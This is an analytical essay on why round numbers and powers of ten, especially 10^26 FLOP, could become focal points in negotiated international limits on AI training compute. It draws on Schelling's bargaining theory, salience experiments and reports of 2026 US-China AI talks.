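# Powers of ten as focal points for negotiated AI compute limits

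## Compute limits and Schelling's idea of a focal point

A negotiated compute limit is an agreement between states not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no government has signed one. No known level of computation separates safe models from dangerous ones, so negotiators would have to choose from a wide range of figures that are all about equally easy to defend.

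Suppose two rival states both prefer some compute limit to none. Both would accept any of many figures, but one wants a high figure and the other a low one. Each suspects that the other would concede rather than lose the agreement, so both have a reason to hold out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied bargains like this in the 1950s. He concluded that the parties tend to settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both of them, even if it does so for reasons that have little to do with the dispute. The figure 10^26 operations, which already appears in AI law, is an obvious candidate.

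### Training compute, caps and reporting thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A data centre that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s performs 10^26 FLOP in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

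The number 10^26 is a power of ten, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Raising a limit from 10^26 to 10^27 looks like a small change on the page, but it allows training runs ten times as large.

People propose limiting compute because a developer can count it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb estimates training compute as six floating-point operations (FLOP) times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can also check the count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite both advantages, along with the correlation between compute and a model's capabilities and risks. They argue that compute is currently the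 most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, which is a more modest use than deciding which models to prohibit.

A cap is a level of training compute above which nobody may train. A reporting threshold is a level above which a developer may still train but takes on duties, such as testing the model or notifying a regulator. The laws that contain the figure 10^26 use it as a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork. If a cap is too low, a state gives up models it wanted, and if it is too high, a rival may build something dangerous. Governments would therefore fight over where to set a cap, but they can be a little careless about where to set a reporting threshold.

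### Why calculation does not settle the number

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes bargainers who disagree about which agreement is best but share an interest in avoiding a failure that would leave them worse off. Such a situation usually has many Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two states each write down a compute cap, and a treaty comes into force only if the figures match. If each expects the other to write 10^26, neither gains by writing anything else. The same is true of 10^27, 3 × 10^26 and every other figure that both prefer to no cap. The analysis therefore explains why the states would want to match, but not which figure they would choose.

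The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. To calculate this, negotiators would need to know which caps each state would accept and how much each state values them. Suppose, for example, that the cap is 10^x FLOP and both states would accept any x from 25 to 28. State A wants a high cap and values it at x − 25, while State B wants a low one and values it at 28 − x. The product (x − 25)(28 − x) is largest at x = 26.5, which gives a cap of about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

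If State B is instead more averse to risk, and values the cap at the square root of 28 − x, the product peaks at x = 27. This change roughly triples the cap, to State B's disadvantage. State A cannot directly observe State B's aversion to risk, and State B would have every reason to hide it. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing what each delegation is trying to conceal.

### Schelling's argument

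In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) started with people who have no conflict. A husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Where she goes depends on where she thinks he will look, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on without end, so he cannot settle on a place by trying to predict her choice. They need a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to the other.

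Schelling gave his students a similar puzzle, in which they had to meet a stranger in New York the next day without being able to arrange a time or place. The American Economic Association recounts that many of them chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. The survey was informal, and a different group might well have chosen another landmark. That is consistent with the theory, since the place only has to be obvious to the people looking for each other.

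*Anchoring for coordination* retells one of Schelling's games in which the two players have opposed interests. You and a partner each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. If both choose heads, you get $1 and your partner gets $3. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed. If the choices differ, neither gets anything. According to the paper, most pairs would settle on heads, because people conventionally name heads first. You would do better with tails but have no way to arrange it, so you take the $1. Schelling calls this tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an outcome without communicating, although they disagree about which outcome is best.

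Schelling thought that parties need an obvious meeting place even in explicit bargaining, such as treaty talks, where they can make offers, argue, threaten and compensate each other. Each side still has to guess when the other will stop conceding. Within the range that both would accept, either side would give up any particular figure rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. A delegation that calls 2.6 × 10^26 its final offer will have to explain why it won't accept 2.7 × 10^26, and it has no reason to give. The offer holds only if each side expects the other to expect no further retreat, so the negotiators have to coordinate their expectations, as the couple in the department store did, even though they can talk to each other.

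Schelling wrote that a conspicuous line rests mainly on the rhetorical question "If not here, where?" A delegation that moves from 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26 has no evident place to stop afterwards. It knows this, so it has a reason to refuse the first small concession, and the other side has a reason to believe the refusal. Moving from 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 gives up no comparable stopping point.

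Schelling's evidence for explicit bargaining was mostly observation. He noted that long negotiations over complicated formulas often ended in equal shares, in shares proportional to some common magnitude such as national income, or in the shares from an earlier negotiation that was logically irrelevant to the new one. The reuse of earlier shares supports him best. Equal shares may win because people think they are fair, but nobody thinks that 10^26 is fair, so evidence from equal splits carries over only partly to compute caps.

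### What could make a cap stand out

An option is salient if it stands out to the people concerned, for whatever reason. Schelling named several sources of salience, including simplicity, uniqueness, precedent and the status quo, and there is a candidate compute cap for each.

A power of ten is simple because it takes only an exponent to state, whereas 2.6 × 10^26 takes an exponent and two more digits. Schelling also ran small experiments in which people had to converge on a number, and these are relevant to how much simplicity helps.

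Precedent favours a number already in law. Schelling thought that precedent had far more influence than its logical or legal force would justify. If he was right, negotiators could adopt a reporting threshold as a cap, even though legislators chose it to decide who should file reports. The figure 10^26 is both simple and already in law, so it is hard to tell how much of its prominence comes from each.

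A limit defined by a named model would be unique. It would prohibit any training run larger than the one that produced a particular, well-known system, and there was only one such run. Schelling pointed out that the couple in the department store cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. Powers of ten have the same problem, because 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are equally simple. Simplicity rules out the figures in between but does not settle which power to choose.

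The status quo as a focal point would mean a freeze, an agreement not to exceed the level reached on a stated date. A freeze is attractive because the parties can agree to it without proposing a number, although they may still have to determine what the level was.

These candidates compete, because a negotiator who expects the other side to think of a freeze will not confidently settle on 10^26, even though it is a round number. Schelling observed that a mediator can also create a focal point by making a dramatic suggestion, and a figure in a widely read draft treaty might become prominent in the same way.

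### Anchors, precedents and bright lines

Discussions of thresholds often confuse the focal point with three related ideas. The confusion probably persists because a single number can be all four at once.

| Notion | What makes a number one | Example with compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focal point | Each side expects the other to expect it | Both delegations arrive assuming that the talks will end at 10^26 FLOP |
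| Anchor | It pulls a person's later estimates or offers towards it | A negotiator who has just read about a 10^26 FLOP model offers 3 × 10^26, having earlier had 10^27 in mind |
| Precedent | An earlier law or agreement contains it | A statute makes developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP |
| Bright line | Both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it | A treaty forbids runs above 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP and fixes how to count them |

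An anchor can affect one person alone, whereas a focal point depends on what each side believes about the other. The negotiator in the table shifts her offer whether or not the other delegation has read the same briefing, and she may not notice the anchor's influence. An anchor that affects only one delegation will move the offers without leading the two sides to agree on a limit.

A precedent helps the parties converge only if both know of it and each knows that the other does. American negotiators might assume that everyone knows a threshold in a California statute, for example, when their Chinese counterparts have barely heard of it.

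A limit's brightness, meaning how easily a breach can be detected, is separate from whether it is a focal point. An inspector with good records can detect a breach of 2.7 × 10^26 as easily as a breach of 10^26. The first figure works as a limit once the parties have agreed on it, but getting them to expect it in the first place is difficult. A freeze at current levels may be the first option that occurs to both governments, but a breach could be hard to detect because neither may know how much compute the other's largest model took.

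### Where US-China talks stand in late 2026

A compute limit would most need the agreement of the United States and China. The two countries have begun to talk about AI, but not about such a limit.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led much of the American side. In May 2026, just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* cited a newspaper profile of Bessent that described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. The two presidents discussed AI guardrails at that summit but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

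In September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Sedensky added that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their existing trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

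After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

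Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

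The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This rule rests on a difference in kind rather than degree, so the two governments could adopt it without choosing a point on a scale.

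No numerical cap on training compute appears in the public accounts of these meetings. Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw more room for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. Outside advisers disagree about how much to ask for. The Center for American Progress wanted the September meeting to start gaining time for AI control to catch up with AI's advances. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries exchange information without trading concessions, and perhaps set red lines once they have rebuilt some trust. On that schedule, they would not bargain over a figure soon. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with import duties and the tariff truce among the issues left over from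 Shenzhen.

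## Why round numbers and powers of ten stand out

Schelling tried out his idea on numbers with a short questionnaire. One item asked people to name an amount of money, which each of them could have if they all named the same amount. Schelling reports in a footnote that 38 of the 41 respondents wrote a power of ten, but only 12 of them chose $1,000,000.

Two people drawn at random from that group would both have written a power of ten about 86 per cent of the time, but both would have written $1,000,000 only about 8 per cent of the time. Schelling did not publish the other answers, so some pairs may have matched on $100 or $1,000. But if no sum was more popular than $1,000,000, the chance of a match on any sum was at most about a quarter, so roundness led people to a power of ten far more reliably than to the same one.

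The prize in this game was the sum itself, so people had a reason to write a large one, but nothing in the game indicated how large. A million may have been the most popular answer because people think of it as a fortune. No level of training compute has a similar reputation outside a small group of specialists. Two of the three people who avoided powers of ten wrote $64 and $64,000, the top prizes on American quiz programmes, so other numbers can also stand out if enough people have heard of them.

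Another item asked for any positive number, again with a prize if everyone agreed, and two-fifths of the respondents wrote 1. Schelling attributed this to logic, presumably because 1 is the smallest positive whole number and there is no largest. The range of possible compute caps has no such obvious endpoint, because each side hides the lowest and highest figures it would accept.

People do not always converge on round numbers. Schelling asked people to circle whichever of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 they thought everyone else would circle. Slightly more chose 7 than 100, and 13 came third. The other three numbers shared four of the 41 votes.

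Schelling called his sample unscientific, and no one who answered could actually win a million dollars. The gap between 38 and 12 is wide enough that a better sample would probably show a similar pattern, though perhaps with a different sum as the most common answer.

### Picking a number and matching one

People might write round numbers simply because those come to mind first, in which case their answers would be weak evidence about coordination. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) separated this possibility from deliberate coordination by comparing people who merely pick an answer with people who try to match someone else's.

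Experimenters gave people a questionnaire with items such as "name a year" and "name a city in England". When asked only for the first answer that came to mind, many people gave their year of birth or their home town, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). When paid for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most wrote London and 1990, the current year at the time. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that later researchers have widely replicated and extended these results.

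So people reason about how to match, rather than just writing down what occurs to them. A person can ask what her partner is likely to think of first, or look for a rule that would lead them both to the same answer if they both followed it. Her own year of birth fails on either approach because her partner does not know it, while "the current year" works on both.

A government's private figures, like a person's year of birth, make poor focal points because the other side may not know them. An American official may have a classified estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but she cannot expect her Chinese counterpart to arrive at the same number. If she rules out numbers that depend on information only her side has, a power of ten is one of the few candidates left.

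The choice of 1990 gives less support to the idea that powers of ten stand out. The year 2000 is rounder and was only ten years away, yet most people who wanted to match chose the current year. Roundness may have helped a little, since 1990 is a multiple of ten, but the simpler explanation is that people chose it because it was the present. A compute limit set at today's level would stand out for the same reason.

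### The 1-2-5 grid

Round numbers include more than powers of ten. In the economist Wulf Albers's theory of which numbers people reach most easily, the basic numbers are 1, 2 and 5 times a power of ten (Albers 1998, *Foundations of a Theory of Prominence in the Decimal System*). A person gets from one to the next by roughly doubling (100, 200, 500, 1,000) or roughly halving (100, 50, 20, 10).

People build other numbers by adding and subtracting basic ones, using each at most once. *The Boundedly Rational Decision Process Creating Probability Responses* (Albers and Guentzel, 1998) gives the example of 42, which is 50 − 10 + 2. By the same method, a cap of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes three steps, (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) × 10^26, while a cap of 2 × 10^26 takes one.

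The psychologists Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of "Prominent Numbers" in open numerical judgment*, propose that people who have to turn a vague impression into a number start from prominent numbers, which are the powers of ten and their doubles and halves. The game theorist Reinhard Selten also worked on prominent numbers. His 2009 paper with Pope and Kube, *Nominalist Heuristics and Economic Theory*, treats the habit of focusing on prominent numbers and ratios as something economic theory should include.

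From 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP there are 5 powers of ten but 13 numbers on the 1-2-5 grid. Two delegations choosing at random would match one time in five if both used powers of ten and one time in thirteen if both used the finer grid, so the coarser set is better for coordination alone. Whether bargainers would limit themselves to powers of ten depends partly on how wide a range they are considering.

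An earlier part of *Foundations of a Theory of Prominence in the Decimal System* (Albers, Albers and colleagues, 1997) proposes that people choose a level of precision that leaves between three and five options within the range of values they consider reasonable. The evidence comes from prices set by firms, people's guesses at town populations, and an experiment that varied how vague the information was. The table applies this rule to compute caps.

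| Range under consideration (FLOP) | Powers of ten | Numbers on the 1-2-5 grid | Coarsest set with three to five options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 to 10^28 | 5 | 13 | Powers of ten |
| 10^25 to 10^27 | 3 | 7 | Powers of ten |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 2 | 4 | 1-2-5 grid |
| 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | 0 | 2 | Whole multiples of 10^26 |

If this carries over, negotiators would think in powers of ten while the range covers a factor of a hundred or more, and turn to the finer grid as the range narrows. That is an extrapolation, because Albers and colleagues studied how one person rounds an uncertain estimate, and two delegations may have different ranges in mind. One could be thinking in powers of ten while the other is already comparing 2 × 10^26 with 5 × 10^26. Both could still consider 10^26, because the finer grid includes every power of ten.

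Bargainers would also have to choose a number other than a power of ten if no power of ten were acceptable to both sides. Suppose the two states would both accept any cap from 1.5 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The values on the 1-2-5 grid in that range are 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26, and roundness gives no reason to prefer either. The cap of about 3.2 × 10^26 that Nash's formula produced in the earlier example doesn't settle the choice, because it lies exactly halfway between them in ratio terms.

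### How often people use round number words

Everyday language is further evidence of which numbers come to mind easily. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, counted number words in seven languages. People generally use larger numbers less often, but there are local peaks at 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. *Numbers in Context* reports that in the English data, drawn from more than a million words of American text, people used 10, 20, 50 and 100, which are all on the 1-2-5 grid, often for their size.

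In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) repeated the exercise with Google's collection of digitised books. They counted how often each number from 1 to 99 appeared in English, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and French. The pattern was almost identical across languages, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between any two. Frequency fell roughly with the square of the number, so a number appeared about a quarter as often as one half its size.

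Apart from that decline, being a multiple of 10 raised a number's frequency the most. The estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.13 for multiples of 10, 0.40 for multiples of 5, 0.13 for multiples of 3 and 0.12 for multiples of 2. Pajot and colleagues reproduced most of the overall curve by assuming that people build every number out of ones by adding and multiplying, but that assumption did not produce the peaks at multiples of 10. Arithmetical simplicity therefore does not explain the peaks, which probably come from the habit of counting in tens.

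All six languages are European, so these counts are only indirect evidence about Chinese negotiators, although Chinese also counts in tens. More importantly, none of this evidence covers numbers anywhere near 10^26. People almost always read that number as "ten to the twenty-six" rather than naming the quantity, and 26 is not a round number. In all six languages, writers used 24 more often than 26, which Pajot and colleagues attribute to its simpler factors (24 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, while 26 is 2 × 13). A negotiator who looked only at the exponent might find 10^25 a rounder cap than 10^26, because 25 is a rounder number than 26.

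### Bargains with money at stake

Schelling noticed that people tend to settle on round numbers in ordinary haggling. He wrote that a car salesman who works out his "rock-bottom" price as $2,507.63 "is fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63". The salesman may really be unable to go lower, but he and the customer both know that $2,500 is just below his price.

In another of Schelling's questionnaire items, people accepted a rounded figure that gave one side slightly less money. One player has lost $16 and another has found it, and they get the money only if they separately write down compatible claims. A mediator suggests that the owner take two-thirds and the finder one-third, "perhaps rounded off" to $11 and $5. An exact split would have given the finder $5.33. All 15 respondents, seven of them playing the finder, claimed the mediator's rounded amounts.

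Rounding is less reliable when no mediator proposes the number. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which two players pooled four aces, worth £10 together, and had to divide the money without talking. A player who had contributed three aces would get £5 from an equal split and £7.50 from a split in proportion to the aces. Among players with three aces, 52 per cent asked for £5 and 12 per cent for £7.50, but 24 per cent asked for £6, the nearest round number between the two. Among players with one ace, 48 per cent asked for £5. When one player asked for £6 and the other for £5, the total exceeded £10 and both got nothing.

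Schelling's best example from diplomacy is the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which the Allies set up in 1943 to help countries recovering from occupation. Governments considered many formulas for sharing the cost and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product, which Schelling called "the simplest conceivable formula and the roundest conceivable number". The United States also wanted this formula, so American influence alone might explain the result. Schelling replied that the American preference perhaps adds as much to the example as it takes away. This is plausible, because a powerful state may get its way more easily when the figure it wants is also the obvious one. We can't tell from this one case how much American influence and roundness each contributed.

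*Focal points and bargaining in housing markets* (Pope, Pope and Sydnor, 2015) reports sharp spikes in final prices at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000, in a large set of American home sales. A house is the most expensive thing most people ever bargain over, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the spikes.

Englmaier, Roider and colleagues (2023), in *Round-Number Effects in Real Estate Prices*, applied the same method to 5.38 million German property sales between 2003 and 2022. They counted the sales at each whole thousand euros, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, and estimated how far the counts at round prices exceeded the curve. At €400,000 the curve implied 1,617 home sales. Round-number effects added another 9,510, an increase of 588 per cent.

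A price had about 3,000 extra sales if it was a multiple of €5,000, about 2,800 more if it was also a multiple of €10,000, and a further 2,900 if it was also a multiple of €50,000. A number that is round at several levels of precision attracts people working at any of them, which fits the idea that a power of ten would still appeal to negotiators as they considered more finely spaced numbers.

American home prices also cluster at multiples of 25,000, but German home prices show no clear extra spike there. Englmaier and colleagues suggest that Americans are more used to quarters because they have a quarter-dollar coin, which has no euro equivalent. If Americans and Germans differ over whether 25 is round, American treaty negotiators should not assume that everyone shares their sense of roundness. A power of ten is therefore a safer choice for a compute limit than 2.5 × 10^26.

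Professional bargainers also settle on round numbers, but less often. Englmaier and colleagues found that about 35 per cent of people who bought a flat to live in paid a multiple of €5,000, compared with about 25 per cent of those who bought one to let. Treaty negotiators with technical advisers are probably more like the landlords.

### Whether the rounding matters

A round figure in a contract is weak evidence that the parties used its roundness to reach agreement. They may have reached a bargain on other grounds and then rounded the figure. People also round when they have nobody to coordinate with. Englmaier and colleagues cite a finding by Converse and Dennis that round trading volumes are more common in American stock markets than one would expect, even though a trader normally decides alone how many shares to order.

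Schelling agreed that his observations would be trivial if they meant only that bargainers round off "the last few cents or miles or people". But he argued that the obvious figure often seemed to give one side bargaining power, rather than merely reflect the power each side already had. He thought a cynic could often have predicted the outcome from the obvious figure, without much regard to the merits of the case.

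The housing studies partly support him. Pope and colleagues conclude that neither convenience nor list prices can easily explain the spikes. Homes that sold at round prices had rarely been advertised at round prices, as Englmaier and colleagues recount, because sellers prefer figures such as $499,000. The round numbers must therefore have emerged during the negotiation, but they may have come from the buyer alone. *Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter?* (2023), which uses confidential records of individual offers, shows that buyers' offers, like final prices, cluster at round numbers. If a buyer rounds out of habit and the seller accepts, the final price is round even though the two sides did not coordinate on a round number.

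Englmaier and colleagues also tested whether round prices favour buyers or sellers. They predicted each property's price from its size, age, location and condition, and found that homes sold at multiples of €50,000 went for between 2 and 7 per cent more than predicted. Simple rounding should lower prices about as often as it raises them, so a consistent premium suggests that round prices favoured sellers. However, for flats bought to let, the estimated premium fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers replaced a simple regression with a more flexible method, and part of the remaining premium could reflect good features of the homes that the data do not record.

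Another objection is that proposing a round number can signal a willingness to concede. In a study of millions of online negotiations, *On the Empirical Content of Cheap Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that sellers in a hurry use round prices to show that they will take less. As Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* explains, they used items from British sellers to check that buyers were responding to the roundness and not to some flaw in the goods. A price that is round in pounds stops being round once the website converts it to dollars, so British buyers saw a round price and American buyers saw the same item without one, and the effect held up in this comparison.

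This implies that 10^26 could be a poor opening offer in compute treaty negotiations but a good final limit. A delegation that opened with it might seem to be giving a rough figure and inviting a counter-offer, whereas a more precise number could look like the product of analysis. Once both sides have revised their offers several times and want to settle, seeming vague matters less because each already has a rough idea of the other's position.

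Rounding also changes a compute cap far more than a house price. Moving a price of around €400,000 to the nearest multiple of €50,000 changes it by 6 or 7 per cent at most, while moving a compute cap to the nearest power of ten can change it by a factor of about 3.2. In the earlier example, State A would lose a third of its gain from having a treaty if the cap went from the Nash level of 3.2 × 10^26 down to 10^26. No government would give that up for neatness, so if rivals did settle on a power of ten against their calculated interests, the pull of round numbers could not be dismissed as trivial.

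House sales are good evidence that round numbers attract bargainers who are already within a few per cent of them, but they cannot show that negotiators would settle on a power of ten for a compute limit. Of the experiments discussed here, only Schelling's money game made people choose between numbers a factor of ten apart. The players all wanted to name the same amount, but most pairs would still have named different ones.

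## How salience depends on units, notation and counting rules

A limit of 10^26 operations is round only to someone who counts in operations and writes the total as a power of ten. A training run of that size takes about 35 million hours on one type of chip, which is not a round number. Roundness can therefore help two delegations converge on a limit only if they describe the options in the same way.

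Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that standard game theory treats the names of the options as irrelevant, even though real people use them to coordinate. Restating a compute cap in dollars changes nobody's payoff, but it may change which cap people expect.

### Frames and labels

The economist Michael Bacharach built variable frame theory, a theory of focal points, on this observation. A frame here is the set of features a person uses to tell the options apart. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) gives the example of a row of bottles, one shaped like a hock bottle and the rest like claret bottles. Two players win if they choose the same bottle. A player who notices the shapes can choose the hock bottle, but one who doesn't can only pick at random. She also can't expect her partner to choose by shape, because that would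 require her to be aware of shapes herself.

The player also has to pay attention to the feature when she chooses. A diplomat may be able to convert operations into dollars, but she won't be drawn to a round sum in dollars unless she is thinking in dollars when she compares the caps.

In *Focal Points*, Janssen (1997) describes a harder case, also from Bacharach. Two players each choose one of ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red, and win a prize if they choose the same one. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which is easy to miss. If both players choose yellow, they match half the time, since they can't tell the two yellow blocks apart. A player who chooses the wavy block will match a partner who has also noticed the grain, but not one who has missed it, because that partner will choose yellow. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only if the partner is more likely than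 not to have noticed the grain.

Compute caps can have the same structure. Suppose 10^26 and 10^27 are the only powers of ten both states would accept, and one delegation knows that a famous model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two sides had to choose a cap without talking, that delegation should choose 5 × 10^26 only if it thinks the other side probably knows about the model too. With three acceptable powers of ten, choosing one at random would produce a match only a third of the time, so a one-in-three chance that the other side knew would be enough.

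*The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) reports an experiment in which players weighed how few objects shared a feature against how likely their partner was to have it in mind. Janssen warns that the theory can explain almost any choice if the only evidence of what people notice is what they choose. Bacharach and Bernasconi therefore used earlier experiments and written reports to estimate what their participants noticed, and with those estimates the theory did quite well. Without similar evidence about American and Chinese negotiators, we can work out what would follow if they shared a frame, but not whether they do.

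In Sugden's *A Theory of Focal Points* (1995), each player has a private description of the game, in which labels identify the options, and follows a rule for choosing among the labels. According to Janssen's summary, whether the players can be sure of a match depends on how closely their labels correspond. If one delegation's briefing lists caps in FLOP and the other's lists them in chip-hours, both could choose the roundest number and arrive at different caps.

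Negotiators, unlike the players in these games, can tell each other what they have noticed. This helps, but if a delegation learns that its rival favours a cap that is a round number of dollars, it may suspect that the rival tried several units until one suited it. A habit that both sides already share is more convincing. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning frames*, model players who learn from experience which frames to use, and their model fits existing data from coordination games well. Regular technical meetings might similarly give two delegations a common frame before they bargain over a number.

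### What 10^26 becomes in other units

One common unit of training compute is the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day of 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. So 10^26 operations is about 1.16 million petaFLOP/s-days. Converting to chips, money or electricity requires assumptions as well as arithmetic.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated in 2024 the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations on the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip. He assumed 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and that training would achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Each chip would then perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and other failures, bringing the total to $104 million.

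The table shows what would happen if negotiators thought in each of these units and chose the nearest power of ten (by ratio). The electricity figure assumes each chip draws its full rated 700 watts, and it excludes cooling and other equipment.

| Unit | 10^26 FLOP in that unit | Nearest power of ten in that unit | Resulting cap in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PetaFLOP/s-days | 1.16 million | 1 million | 8.6 × 10^25 |
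| H100-hours | 34.7 million | 100 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Dollars | $69.4 million | $100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Dollars, allowing for failures | $104 million | $100 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Electricity for the chips | 24 gigawatt-hours | 10 gigawatt-hours | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The highest cap in the last column is seven times the lowest, although every row assumes the same starting amount of compute and the same preference for powers of ten. A cap in megawatts would be even harder to compare, because megawatts measure the rate of energy use. The same run would draw about 10 megawatts if it lasted 100 days, but about 34 if it lasted 30.

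With the allowance for failures, 10^26 operations cost almost exactly $100 million, so a negotiator thinking in dollars and one thinking in operations might choose the same limit. But this match depends on one chip at one price. For the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, Clark estimates about 150 million chip-hours and $119 million, before any allowance for failures. A cap in dollars or chip-hours would also allow more training as chips improve, which is a good reason for a treaty to count operations instead.

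Negotiators in other fields have settled on units in which the agreed number is round. Schuessler and van der Rijt (2019), in *Focal Points in Negotiation*, mention NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence and the 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions that a group of European countries agreed in 1985. In euros or tonnes, these commitments would differ from country to country and rarely be round.

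### Number words and exponents

English has a new name for every third power of ten at this scale, such as septillion for 10^24 and octillion for 10^27. The International System of Units has prefixes for the same two numbers, yotta and ronna. Chinese and Japanese number words go up in steps of ten thousand, so both languages have names for 10^24 (*zǐ* in Chinese) and 10^28 (*ráng*), but none for the powers in between.

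The number 10^26 has no name of its own in English, Chinese or the SI prefixes. It is a hundred septillion, a hundred *zǐ*, or 100 yottaFLOP. Between 10^12 and 10^36, only 10^24 has its own name in all three systems. Negotiators who thought in names would therefore have a reason to converge on a cap of 10^24, a hundred times smaller than 10^26.

Engineers and lawyers on both sides write exponents rather than these names, and pupils in both countries learn scientific notation. I think this reply works for the specialists who would draft a treaty, but less well for the politicians and journalists who would have to explain it. Several websites that linked to Clark's post quoted the EU's threshold of 10^25 as "greater than 1025" because the superscript had dropped out.

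Exponents also avoid a problem with ordinary words, which can be more common in one country than in another. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2020), in *A Notion of Prominence for Games with Natural-Language Labels*, asked people in Britain and the United States to match a partner's choice from short lists of words, such as paprika, curry and chili. "Curry" is the most frequent of the three in British books, and "chili" in American ones. Participants tended to choose words that were common in their own country's English, but relied on this less when they knew their partner lived in the other country. They matched more often when they knew their partner lived in the same country. An American and a Chinese official share far less vocabulary than these participants did, but both would write 10^26 the same way.

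### Meeting in the middle

What counts as a compromise can also depend on whether negotiators think in exponents or quantities. Suppose one state proposes a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the other proposes 10^27, and they agree to split the difference. Averaging the exponents gives a cap of 10^26, while averaging the quantities gives about 5 × 10^26.

Each method looks fair in its own terms. Splitting the exponents (the geometric mean) moves both sides by a factor of ten. If they split the quantities instead (the arithmetic mean), the state that wanted a high cap gives up about half of what it asked for, while the other accepts about 50 times what it proposed. The arithmetic mean of two different positive numbers is always higher than their geometric mean, so a state that wants a high cap has a reason to talk about quantities. Talking about dollars would serve it equally well, as long as cost rises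 in proportion to compute.

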